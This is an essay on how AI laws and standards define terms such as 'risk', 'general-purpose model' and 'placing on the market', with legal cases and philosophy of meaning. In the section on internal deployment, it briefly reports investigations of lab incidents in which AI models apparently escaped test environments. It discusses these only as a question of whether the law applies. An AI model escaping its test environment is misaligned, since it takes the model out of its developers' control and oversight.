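In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute, the federal body that tests advanced models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new name did not affect the definition of "safe" in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, because version 1.0 is still current. NIST is revising the framework, and a July 2025 White House plan told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of these appears in the definition of "safe".

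On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in official communications and other nonstatutory documents. *AI by any other name?* (Dickey) explains that for now the new term covers the same technologies as the existing statutory definition of AI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) points out that "superintelligence" typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Under the order, the term can include a spam filter that learns from examples, which researchers wouldn't call superintelligence.

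NIST soon began using the new vocabulary. In October, NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) listed "super intelligence" alongside privacy and cybersecurity as an area of technology risk. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft that keeps the title of AI 100-2 but is renumbered SP 2400-102 and focuses on attacks on "Agentic SI Systems". NIST describes the draft's terminology as consistent with the research literature. This description fits terms like "evasion" and "poisoning", but hardly fits "SI system". Comments on the draft close on 18 December. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published later in November, refers to the renamed centre as "CAISSI".

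The order governs only how agencies write. Dickey notes that nobody has to rewrite existing regulations or contracts, and that statutes and company policies may keep using "AI". Trump also told his science adviser to propose legislation on a federal definition of "super intelligence" (SI) within 60 days. In early December, Giella reported that some agencies were still writing "AI". For a company, the most likely mistake is to assume that a new NIST document on SI covers only future systems, when it may apply to software the company already sells.

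### How a voluntary definition acquires force

Some statutes cite a technical document by name. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires anyone who uses an AI system to control critical infrastructure to have a reasonable risk management policy that considers the latest version of NIST's framework or another recognised one. Because the policy only has to "consider" a framework, an operator could reject NIST's definition of "safe" for good reasons and still comply.

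A contract can make the duty much stricter for the companies that sign it. Pentagon contracts routinely require suppliers that handle sensitive but unclassified information to follow a NIST cybersecurity standard, SP 800-171. A supplier that wants the work has to accept the standard's definitions along with its requirements. There is no equally settled example for AI terms. The defence act for 2026 directed the Pentagon to create a framework for assessing the security of AI it buys. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the Pentagon to consider NIST's AI guidance when it does so, because it has often made NIST's cybersecurity standards compulsory.

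A legal safe harbour protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, includes one. A company that discovers a violation through its own internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's AI 600-1 or another recognised framework. A company that relies on AI 600-1 therefore has a reason to look for "confabulation" as NIST defines it, even if its engineers use a different term.

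The Montana and Texas laws each refer to the latest version of a NIST document, so NIST can change what the laws refer to without a vote in either state. If NIST changed its framework's definition of "safe", operators in Montana that use the framework would have to consider the new definition.

The EU's presumption of conformity gives a standard more weight than Montana's duty to consider one. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The law then presumes that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. This presumption can fail, so the Commission slightly overstated its effect when it described manufacturers who rely on cited standards as "automatically deemed compliant" in a reply to the European Ombudsman. According to the Commission's *General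 FAQ*, the presumption shifts the burden of proof, so the authorities have to show that the provider does not comply. A provider may also ignore the standard and show compliance another way.

The final version of EN 18286 is the first standard to give providers a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, records that the European standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Until then, providers gained no presumption from following the standard's definitions. Since publication, the same wording could help them in a dispute with a regulator.

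An international certificate does not have the same effect. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for managing AI within an organisation, and companies may already follow it. But the European Commission considers the standard's goals and definitions inconsistent with the quality management system that the AI Act requires, so it asked for a separate European standard.

### Two meanings of "risk"

ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. An effect is any deviation from the expected, so it can be good or bad. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, which covers only bad effects. This definition comes from product safety. ISO and IEC define risk in almost the same words in their guide for people who write safety standards. The conflict is therefore as much between two traditions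 within international standards as between standards and the law.

The definitions give different answers for a company that sells software for ranking job applicants.

| Possible event | ISO 31000 | AI Act, Article 3(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Sales are twice the forecast | A risk, with a positive effect | Not a risk |
| A supplier delays the launch by six months | A risk | Not a risk |
| The software unfairly rejects applicants from one ethnic group, and nobody notices | A risk only if it affects one of the company's objectives | A risk |
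| A regulator discovers this and fines the company | A risk | The harm to applicants is a risk, but the fine is not |

The ISO definition is useful to a manager, who has to weigh opportunities against dangers and can use it to treat a late supplier and a lawsuit in the same way. The company could also make fair treatment of applicants one of its objectives, which would bring the third event within the definition. But a regulator can't rely on the company to choose that objective. Article 3(2) defines risk by how likely harm is and how severe it would be, regardless of what the company wants. Under that definition, the company also can't offset the harm with extra profit when it estimates the risk.

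European standards writers are not free to choose between these definitions. In June 2025 the Commission sent its current instructions to CEN and its sister body CENELEC, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). The instructions on terminology are unusually detailed:

- A harmonised standard must not contradict any definition in the AI Act.
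- If its definition of a term differs from the Act's without contradicting it, the writers have to point out the difference in the foreword and in an annex, and state that the Act's definition prevails.
- If the Act does not define a term, the writers may define it, but not in a way that contradicts the legislature's intent.
- All the standards have to rely on a common set of terms, taken as far as possible from international standards that are compatible with the Act.

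The Commission instructed the writers of the standard on risk management to understand "risk" as the probability and severity of harm. This rules out using the ISO 31000 definition with only a note in the foreword, which could otherwise be defended on the grounds that harm is one kind of effect, so the definition differs from the Act's without conflicting with it.

CEN's draft of EN 18286 follows the instruction, with one small departure. It defines risk as the probability of an occurrence of harm combined with the severity "of that event", instead of the Act's "of that harm". The change probably makes no practical difference, because the draft defines severity by the possible consequences of harm. If it did make a difference, the Act's wording would prevail.

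The draft still uses the wider sense of "risk" in a separate clause on "risks related to the functioning of the quality management system". An example would be losing the only employee who understands the records. ISO's management standards treat that as a risk even if it could not harm anyone, but under the draft's own definition it is a risk only if it could lead to harm.

Another definition in the draft differs from the Act's in a way that might be permissible. Under the Act, an unplanned change to a system after its release is a "substantial modification" if it affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The draft refers instead to all "applicable regulatory requirements", which include at least the AI Act and may include other laws, and it has a note about the rewording. A change that affected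 only a medical device's compliance with medical law could therefore be a substantial modification under the draft but not under the Act. A provider could follow the draft's broader definition as a precaution, but an authority would have to apply the Act's.

The definition of "harm" is more important, because the Act doesn't have one for the writers to copy. The traditional definition in product safety covers injury, damage to health, and damage to property or the environment. The draft adds interference with fundamental rights, and a note extends harm to psychological, societal and economic effects. This fits the Act, which aims to protect fundamental rights, among other things. But it means a committee of experts has supplied much of the content of a definition that legislators wrote.

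### "Accuracy" and "quality"

The European Commission also tells standards writers to understand "accuracy" as a system's capability to perform the task for which its provider designed it. It warns them not to confuse this with statistical accuracy, which is only one possible measure of performance. Suppose 10 people in a group of 1,000 have a disease, and a screening system declares everyone healthy. It is right about 990 of them, so its statistical accuracy is 99%, but it cannot do its task. NIST's framework defines accuracy as closeness to the true values, which is nearer to the statistical meaning. An American company that reported 99% accuracy in NIST's sense could not use that figure alone to show accuracy in the European sense.

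"Quality" departs furthest from ordinary usage. ISO's general vocabulary defines quality as the degree to which an object's inherent characteristics fulfil requirements, including what customers expect. The CEN draft removes the reference to degree and limits the requirements to regulatory ones. Under this definition, whether software has quality depends only on whether it complies with the law, even if customers hate it. The committee acknowledges this in a note that contrasts its definition with ISO's. This stipulative definition is sensible for a document about legal compliance, but using it to sell a product would mislead people.

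### Where the European standards stand

The Commission first asked for AI standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed it. The new request of June 2025 gave them until 31 August, about ten weeks later, and they missed that deadline too, according to the European Parliament. The request covers ten areas:

- risk management
- data quality and governance
- record keeping
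- transparency
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management
- conformity assessment

As of October 2026, only the quality management standard, EN 18286, was in place as a harmonised standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as part of a suite of related standards, but the others were still under development. They include the risk management standard, EN 18228, from which the draft of EN 18286 borrowed its definitions of "risk", "harm" and "severity". If those definitions change before EN 18228 is finished, the two standards may no longer use the common set of terms that the Commission asked for. The Commission's request, as adopted, expires on 28 February 2027.

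The Digital Omnibus postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, partly because the standards were late. As a result, providers can already be presumed to meet some requirements more than a year before those requirements apply.

Outsiders have found it hard to follow how the committees reach their definitions. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Experts from industry, academia and civil society take part through their national standards bodies, while Commission officials attend meetings but don't draft. A provider needs to know what "harm" means in a standard before it can tell whether it has followed it, but companies usually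 have to buy finished standards. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that an overriding public interest justifies the disclosure of harmonised standards, so the public can request access to them.

The AI Act would also give general-purpose models, including the most powerful ones, a presumption of conformity if they follow a harmonised standard, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for them. It directs providers to the Code of Practice instead, which it describes as a comparable practical tool. According to the European Parliament's briefing, however, a provider that follows the Code does not gain the presumption. No harmonised standard yet defines "systemic risk", "loss of control" or "deception" for these providers, so they have to work from the Act, the Commission's guidelines and the Code.

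## Do binding definitions end disputes about meaning?

A binding definition settles some disputes about a word, but people can still argue about the words in the definition. US federal computer crime law defines "exceeds authorized access" as, roughly, using permitted access to a computer to obtain information that one is not entitled "so" to obtain. Van Buren v. United States (2021) concerned a Georgia police officer who had permission to search a database and was paid to search it for a private purpose. Both sides accepted that the definition applied, but the Supreme Court split six to three over how to read it. *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People* (Tobia, Slocum and Nourse, 2023) describes how Justice Barrett's majority opinion treated "access" as a technical term, while Justice Thomas's dissent relied on ordinary meaning and reached the opposite result.

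### Open texture

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the source of such disputes "open texture". A rule has open texture if its words leave some future cases undecided, however carefully it was drafted. Hart took the term from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann and developed the idea in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His best-known example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars.

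Hart gave two reasons why drafters can't avoid this. They don't know every future combination of facts, and so they haven't decided what they would want in the cases they failed to imagine. The council may not have considered whether it cares more about quiet or about children's games until somebody rides a toy car into the park.

The council could respond by defining a vehicle as, for example, "a motor-driven machine that carries people on wheels". This clearly excludes ordinary bicycles. But people might disagree about a bicycle whose motor only helps the rider pedal, because "motor-driven" has open texture too. The definition also plainly covers motorised wheelchairs, which the council surely never meant to ban.

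Compute thresholds are attractive partly because numbers leave less room for doubt than words. But a provider still has to decide what counts as training compute, and a threshold doesn't clarify a phrase like "significant generality".

### Who settles the doubtful cases

In the EU, the Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the AI Act means. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* notes that the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models reserve authoritative interpretation for the Court and add that each case needs its own assessment.

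A provider will usually have to deal with the Commission's interpretation long before a court rules on it. A dispute reaches the Court only if someone challenges a decision or a national court refers a question, which can take years. The Commission's AI Office can already enforce the duties on general-purpose models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office gained that power on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. A provider may therefore follow the Commission's non-binding interpretation for years because challenging it in court would be slow and expensive.

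American courts also decide what statutes mean. Since Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024), federal judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous federal statute. California's courts have the final say on what SB 53 means.

Judges and lawyers use several methods to interpret a doubtful text. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of one part of the Code, lists the common ones:

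- **Literal:** the ordinary meaning of the text.
- **Systematic:** the surrounding text and related laws.
- **Teleological, or purposive:** the purpose of the term or the statute.

The analysis also considers general principles of EU law, including *effet utile*, under which a reading should leave a provision with some practical effect.

A literal reading is harder in the EU than in California because the AI Act exists in 24 equally authentic language versions, so the ordinary sense of an English word can't settle a question alone. Purpose can matter even when the words look clear. Hart's critic Lon Fuller imagined local patriots who want to mount a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal as a memorial, in a park where vehicles are banned. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but a judge who knows why the council made the rule might well allow it. Different methods of interpretation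 can also give different answers, and EU law has no fixed ranking for them, though judges seldom use purpose to contradict clear words.

### Is a protein model "general-purpose"?

ESM3 is a family of AI models for designing proteins. A user enters partial information about a protein, such as part of its amino acid sequence, part of its three-dimensional structure or keywords for its biological function, and the model predicts the rest. *The Case for ESM3*, by Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, examines whether such a model counts as general-purpose under the AI Act. If it doesn't, it can't be classed as having systemic risk, however dangerous it is.

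Qureshi and colleagues think those dangers deserve attention. They compared ESM3's abilities with a seven-step model of a biological attack and judged that ESM3 could make four of the steps easier. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective, and they cite other researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk.

Article 3(63) requires significant generality, the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and the potential for integration into other software. ESM3 clearly meets the last requirement. It can also generate new protein sequences, predict their structures, work back from a structure to a sequence, label a protein's functions and refine a design over several rounds. A biologist might count these as five distinct tasks. Someone comparing ESM3 with a chatbot that drafts contracts and repairs software might count only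 one, work on proteins. The definition doesn't determine which count is right, so the next step is to look at the surrounding texts.

| Text | What it contributes | Favours including ESM3? |
|---|---|---|
| Recital 97 | Repeats the condition of generality without explaining it | Neither way |
| Recital 98 | Treats models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale self-supervised training as general | Yes |
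| Recital 99 | Gives models that generate text, audio, images or video as examples | No |
| Recital 110 | Lists biological risks and easier weapons development among systemic risks | Yes |
| Annex XIII | Mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output | Yes |
| Commission guidelines | Look for language, or images or video made from text | No |

The reference to biological sequences in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act does not settle whether a model built only for such sequences counts as general-purpose. The annex helps to decide which general-purpose models carry systemic risk, so it applies only after a model has qualified as general-purpose. The reference could also be to chatbots, since they can read and write biological sequences too.

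The guidelines are the main obstacle to classifying ESM3 as a general-purpose AI model. Researchers often call systems like ESM3 "protein language models", so a provider might ask whether a string of amino acids counts as language. That reading is difficult because the guidelines' explanation refers to speech and to using language to communicate and reason. The guidelines also give a model trained specifically for "physical systems" as an example of one that is not general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the guidelines provide no clear basis for classifying ESM3 as general-purpose.

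Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to the smallest version of ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters and which anyone can download. That figure almost certainly belongs to the version with 98 billion parameters, because by the Commission's formula, training the smallest version on the 771 billion tokens they report takes about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The downloadable version would then fail both parts of the Commission's criterion, since it was trained with too little compute and doesn't generate human language. But it exceeds the threshold of a billion parameters in Recital 98, so the recital and the guidelines conflict over the version that Qureshi and colleagues worry about most.

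A model that fails the criterion could still be general-purpose, because the guidelines call the criterion "indicative". But the European Commission's online summary omits that word and presents compute and language as the test. A small biotechnology company that read only the summary could reasonably treat that test as conclusive.

The best argument for including ESM3 is based on the legislators' purpose. They were worried about biological weapons, and a test built around human language leaves out a model that might help someone make them. This is a good reason to regulate ESM3, but it doesn't show that the model is general. A model that could do only one very dangerous thing would suit that purpose even better, although it would be further from meeting the definition.

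Qureshi and colleagues suggest several remedies:

- The Commission could read "generality" broadly and designate ESM3 under Article 51.
- It could revise its guidelines, for example by adding a test for models that do many different things within one field.
- Legislators could amend the Act so that a model can carry systemic risk without being general-purpose.
- Other laws, such as the EU's export controls on dual-use goods, could cover biological models.

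They prefer designation combined with new guidelines, which the Commission could issue without anyone else's agreement. ESM3 might then count as a general-purpose model even though neither it nor the Act had changed. The Commission would still have to find that ESM3's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models, and it isn't obvious how to compare skill at protein design with skill at writing software. Only the amendment would make "generality" irrelevant, but it would also take the longest.

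### Models that stay inside the company

Companies often use a model internally before releasing it, and some models are never released. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before the public could use it. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on placing a model on the market, so it matters whether internal use can count as doing so. OpenAI's security incident of July 2026 revived the question because an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in it, as *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) explains.

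On a narrow reading, a company that uses its own general-purpose model internally hasn't placed it on the market. Article 2 applies the EU AI Act to providers who place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, so the legislators knew how to cover internal use and did so only for systems. Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. And "market" ordinarily suggests a buyer or user outside the company.

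The broad reading starts from the Act's definition of making a model available, which requires a commercial activity but not a sale. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, takes the meaning of "commercial activity" from other EU texts. The Commission's guide to product rules describes it as providing goods in a business-related context, and the regulation on deforestation includes use in a trader's own business. On this reading, a company that gives its staff a model to use might have placed it on the market. Pistillo admits that this strains the natural meaning of "placing on the market" and removes most of the difference between that and putting into service.

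Pistillo finds another argument more persuasive. Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into one of the provider's own AI systems and puts that system into service. Engineers usually give a model an interface, tools and access to files, which arguably makes it part of a system, although *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) describes the line between models and systems as legally uncertain. Pistillo adds that the narrow reading could have the odd result of covering internal systems built on weak models but not those built on the most capable ones.

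Recital 97 also exempts a provider's own model when it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. This exemption would be unnecessary if internal use never counted, which favours the broad reading under the principle of *effet utile*, that provisions should be read so that they have an effect. The European Commission interprets the duties as covering internal processes that are essential to a product or service, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

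The recital adds that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations, which suggests that the exemption doesn't help providers of the most capable models. A defender of the narrow reading could answer that the "relevant" obligations are only those that begin once a model is on the market. They could also argue that a recital can help explain an article but can't override it, a principle that Pistillo accepts.

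Even if internal use can count, two research exclusions in the EU AI Act may apply. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a provider puts a system into service or places it on the market. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". According to Recital 25, product-oriented research, by contrast, is exempt only until the resulting system or model is put into service or placed on the market.

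The difference between scientific and product-oriented research matters because AI companies increasingly use their own models to develop new ones. The Act defines neither term, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals regulation. That regulation limits scientific research to work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research can take place in a pilot plant or in full production. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would be scientific research. Using a model to make the company's processors run more efficiently would be product-oriented.

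The analogy gives sensible results in these examples but is weaker elsewhere. Some pure science is done on a very large scale, as at the particle physics laboratory CERN, and EU data protection law counts technological development and privately funded work as scientific research. Pistillo treats the chemicals regulation only as a starting point.

The Commission and its critics are now arguing publicly over these exclusions. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic that raises the question of whether the Act applies to models that get out of a test environment. The lawyer Barry Scannell told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" doesn't apply to development and testing, in comments reproduced in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). An unnamed Commission official replied that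 the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but can if a model gets out and affects the EU market.

The official's argument is hard to support with the definitions. "Placing on the market" requires someone to supply the model, and a company that loses control of a model hasn't supplied it to anyone. An effect on the EU market is part of the definition of systemic risk, but under Article 2 it doesn't determine whether the Act applies to a model. Pistillo's argument gives the Commission a stronger case if staff in the EU were already using the model as part of a working system, but helps much less if the model was only being tested.

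| Situation | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers train and test a new model | Outside the Act | Outside |
| Staff in Dublin use an unreleased model with systemic risk, built into a coding tool, for everyday work | The model is outside | Inside |
| Researchers build a small flawed model only to study the flaw | Outside | Outside |
| A model under test gets out and affects a business in the EU | Outside | Inside, according to the Commission official |

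The narrow reading seems right about testing, which Article 2(8) addresses directly, while the broad reading has better support once a system is in regular use. But nobody can be sure where testing ends, particularly if engineers use a model for real work to see how well it performs.

California's drafters avoided much of this dispute. As Pistillo notes, SB 53 expressly requires large frontier developers to assess catastrophic risk from "internal use" of their frontier models, so these developers can't argue that the duty depends on a sale.

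### When a defined term keeps its ordinary meaning

ESM3 and internal use are hard cases because the definitions are unclear. In Bond v. United States (2014), the definition seemed clear, but most of the US Supreme Court justices found the result it gave hard to believe.

Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had fathered her friend's unborn child. She repeatedly spread two toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob. The friend usually noticed the chemicals and suffered only a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a court sentenced her to six years in prison.

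The law defined a "chemical weapon" as a toxic chemical, unless the person intended it for a peaceful or other permitted purpose. It defined a "toxic chemical" as any chemical that could cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals through its action on life processes. Drafters expect readers to substitute the second definition into the first, and on that reading Bond had used a chemical weapon.

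All nine judges voted to overturn the conviction, but they disagreed about the definition. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six of them, held that the law did not clearly cover Bond's crime. Under a literal reading, a parent who planned to poison the family's goldfish with vinegar would also possess a chemical weapon. Roberts wrote that judges may consider the ordinary meaning of a defined term, particularly when the definition is much broader. People associate the term "chemical weapon" with war and terrorism and would not use it for what Bond did.

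Roberts also relied on the division of power between Congress and the states. States normally punish local assaults, and the Court expects Congress to be clear if it wants to bring such crimes under federal law. The definition was so broad for the term it defined that the Court was not convinced Congress had been clear enough.

Justice Scalia, joined on this point by Justices Thomas and Alito, thought the definition plainly covered Bond. He objected that defining a term would be of little use if its ordinary meaning could override an unambiguous definition. Scalia and Thomas would have overturned the conviction because they thought Congress had no constitutional power to punish the crime.

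Scalia's objection is strong if one considers only what a stipulative definition is. Canada's Criminal Code can count pigs as cattle, and no judge may release a pig thief on the grounds that pigs aren't ordinarily called cattle. Roberts, however, used the ordinary meaning as evidence of what Congress intended. Legislators who write "chemical weapon" instead of "harmful substance" probably have in mind injuries more serious than a burnt thumb.

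Bond remains an unusual case. In Digital Realty Trust v. Somers (2018), the law at issue defined a "whistleblower" as someone who reports a violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Somers had reported concerns only to senior managers, which most people would call whistleblowing. The Court held unanimously that the definition prevailed and that this law's protection against retaliation did not cover Somers. The Court had used ordinary meaning to narrow a very broad definition in Bond, but it would not use it to widen the narrow definition in this case.

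An alarming term in an AI law can therefore give a company an argument for reading its definition narrowly, but the argument is weaker when the definition is precise. California's legislature chose the number 50 deliberately, so a court would have little reason to ignore it even if someone claimed that an incident with 51 deaths isn't a catastrophe in the ordinary sense. A court would also have little reason to ignore the computing threshold for a mediocre model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, even if its developer protested that it is nowhere near the frontier. Courts applying a state's own law also have no need to protect the states from Congress, which was a large part of the reasoning in Bond.

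Definitions made entirely of words leave more room for such arguments. For example, a provider could argue that the Code of Practice's broad definition of deception doesn't cover a chatbot that invents court cases, because "deception" ordinarily implies some aim to mislead. A European judge could reach that conclusion without Bond, since the Code's separate entry for hallucination supports it on a systematic reading.

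SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control", so a court would have to choose between the ordinary sense and the technical sense that researchers use, much as the judges in Van Buren disagreed about "access". Drafters can reduce these arguments by choosing a label with few associations, such as "covered model", but a reader learns more from "catastrophic risk" than from "category 1 risk".

### Do readers apply the definition or the ordinary sense?

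Roberts's opinion depended partly on a claim about how an educated speaker of English would describe Bond's crime. Researchers in experimental jurisprudence, which uses surveys and experiments to study legal concepts, have begun to test such claims.

In *Statutory Interpretation From the Outside*, Tobia, Slocum and Nourse (2022) investigated which canons, the rules of thumb judges use to read statutes, reflect the way ordinary people read rules. One traditional canon, for example, limits a general phrase at the end of a list to things similar to those on the list. In the study, 4,500 people in the United States and a sample of law students judged hypothetical cases designed to match the conditions in which judges apply the canons.

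In many of the results, people didn't give the words of a rule their full literal scope, a tendency Tobia and colleagues call "intuitive anti-literalism". For instance, they tended to limit words like "any" to the things the rule seemed to be about. This fits the majority's approach in Bond, where the definition covered "any chemical" with certain effects but the Court declined to include every such chemical.

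*Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People*, a later paper by Tobia and colleagues, reports five studies with a total of 4,365 participants. The studies tested, among other things, whether people think legal experts know better what legal terms mean, whether people defer to those experts' interpretations, and whether they presume that words in a law have their ordinary sense. Participants considered both whether a term appeared in a law and whether it was a legal or an ordinary term. They regularly took phrases in laws to have technical legal meanings, "not only ordinary ones".

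These findings support different predictions about how people read statutory definitions. People who expect laws to use words in special senses should be willing to accept a definition that departs from ordinary usage. But people who read rules less literally than the wording allows might still narrow that definition until it resembles the ordinary sense. Consequences could matter too. Slocum (2026) describes *Pragmatic Textualism*, a 2025 article written with Tobia, as the first empirical study of whether ordinary people implicitly consider consequences when they interpret rules. A reader might, for example, apply a definition more strictly when the result is a form to fill in than when it is a prison sentence.

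None of these experiments directly tests whether readers apply a stipulated definition or revert to the ordinary sense, and Slocum's list of publications up to May 2026 doesn't include one that does. A fairly simple direct test would give two groups the same definition and the facts of Bond, attaching the definition to "chemical weapon" for one group and to an invented word for the other. If fewer people in the first group said that the definition covered Bond's actions, the familiar term would be affecting how they applied it. The same method would work for "deception" or "systemic risk", with engineers and compliance officers as participants.

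The evidence on explicit definitions is mostly indirect, such as the Canadian drafters' warning about "cattle". Bond offers a little more, since all nine justices had read the definition and only three thought it settled what the statute covered. But the other six had constitutional reasons for reading it narrowly, so their votes don't show how an engineer would read a definition in the AI Act.

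## Does legal force solve the implementation problem?

Legal force solves part of the implementation problem. A legislature can decide what a word means in its own law and penalise companies that don't act on that meaning, but it can't do the same for the word in general use. Philosophers disagree about whether this limited control amounts to changing the word's meaning. The EU's first months of enforcement provide some evidence of how well legal force works in practice.

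### Cappelen's pessimism and Deutsch's dilemma

Cappelen argues that we mostly don't know the facts that fix a word's meaning and couldn't control them if we did, because they include the word's history and billions of other people's uses of it. Neither difficulty applies to a term's meaning within a statute. A few lines of text fix the meaning of "frontier model" in SB 53. Anyone can read them, and the California Legislature can change them with a vote.

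However, legislators have to write those lines in ordinary words. The EU's legislators could choose to define a general-purpose model by its "significant generality", but they only partly control what that definition means, because they have no more control than anyone else over what people mean by "generality".

Deutsch (2020), in *Speaker's reference, stipulation, and a dilemma for conceptual engineers*, raises a different difficulty. He distinguishes a word's semantic meaning in a language such as English from its speaker's meaning, which is what a particular person uses it to communicate. Suppose someone announces that for the next minute "dog" will mean cats. Listeners will rightly take "dogs purr" as a remark about cats, but the English word "dog" still refers to dogs during that minute. Deutsch thinks that even if the speaker's loyal followers adopted the new usage permanently, they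 would change only what they themselves meant.

Conceptual engineers therefore face a dilemma. They don't know how to change a word's semantic meaning, and although they can immediately change what they themselves mean by it, Deutsch considers this trivial. He accepts that semantic meanings change, as when "meat" stopped meaning food in general, but nobody knows how many speakers must adopt a new usage, or for how long, before that happens. Deutsch also denies that the problem stems from externalism, so rejecting Cappelen's externalist theory of meaning wouldn't solve it.

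Deutsch allows exceptions, most clearly for new technical terms, which have no established meaning to displace. Some legal terms come close to this, such as "dual-use foundation model", which was an unfamiliar phrase when Biden's executive order defined it. But "deception" had a meaning long before the Code of Practice.

### Replies to the dilemma

In a 2021 reply, the philosopher Steffen Koch argued that Deutsch had overlooked a third possibility, changing what many people in a community mean by a word. This isn't trivial, because it is harder than announcing one's own usage, and it doesn't require a change in semantic meaning. Koch also argued that even changing semantic meanings is no less feasible than other ambitious projects, such as campaigning against poverty, which few people would call pointless even though the campaigners don't control the economy. In separate work, he argues that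 nobody can change a meaning at will, but a community may be able to change one gradually if enough members keep applying the word in the new way.

A legislature is unusually well placed to bring about the change Koch describes, because it can give lawyers, engineers and officials at many organisations a reason to use "systemic risk" in one sense when they deal with each other, without having to persuade them that it is a good one.

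Another philosopher, Sigurd Jorem, thinks the implementation problem looks worse than it is because people consider too few ways of implementing a new meaning. He describes four, which would apply to "frontier model" roughly as follows.

| Option | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standing meaning | The word's conventional meaning in a language | English speakers everywhere come to use "frontier model" for any broadly trained model above 10^26 operations |
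| Meaning modulation | What the word expresses in a particular context | People at a meeting about compliance adjust the ordinary sense to suit the discussion |
| Speaker-meaning | What a particular speaker intends | A lawyer tells a client, "By 'frontier model' I mean one above 10^26" |
| Different language | Which language people are using | People use a variant of English in which the phrase has the statutory meaning |

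Jorem agrees that changing the standing meaning of a common English word such as "cause" is largely infeasible. But he argues that some of the other options are feasible and worthwhile, so there is no implementation problem worth worrying about.

A statutory definition isn't an attempt to change a term's standing meaning, since its scope clause limits it to the statute. Speaker-meaning is also a poor fit, because many legislators may vote for a definition without reading it, and a company can't avoid its duties by announcing that it means something else by "frontier model".

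The choice between the other two options is closer. Meaning modulation starts from a word's ordinary sense. For example, when a host says "everyone is here", guests understand "everyone" as everyone invited. Legal definitions that use "includes" work somewhat like this, but those that use "means" replace the ordinary sense. Canada's definition of "cattle" covers pigs, and English speakers would probably never stretch the ordinary word that far.

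The different-language option therefore best describes the main definitions in the AI Act and SB 53, though this "language" differs from English in only a few dozen terms. Judges don't always treat it as separate from English. In Bond, Scalia treated the statute's definitions as complete in themselves, while Roberts let the ordinary sense of "chemical weapon" limit the definition, which is closer to modulation.

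### Norms, sanctions and legitimacy

Jorem's options describe what kind of change a reformer could aim for, but they don't explain why anyone else would go along with it. Christian Nimtz, also a philosopher, answers that reformers should try to change the social norms that govern how people apply a word. In the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's influential account, people follow a social norm because they expect others to follow it and believe others expect the same of them. If such norms govern how people classify things, a reformer can try to change people's expectations without knowing everything that fixes a word's meaning.

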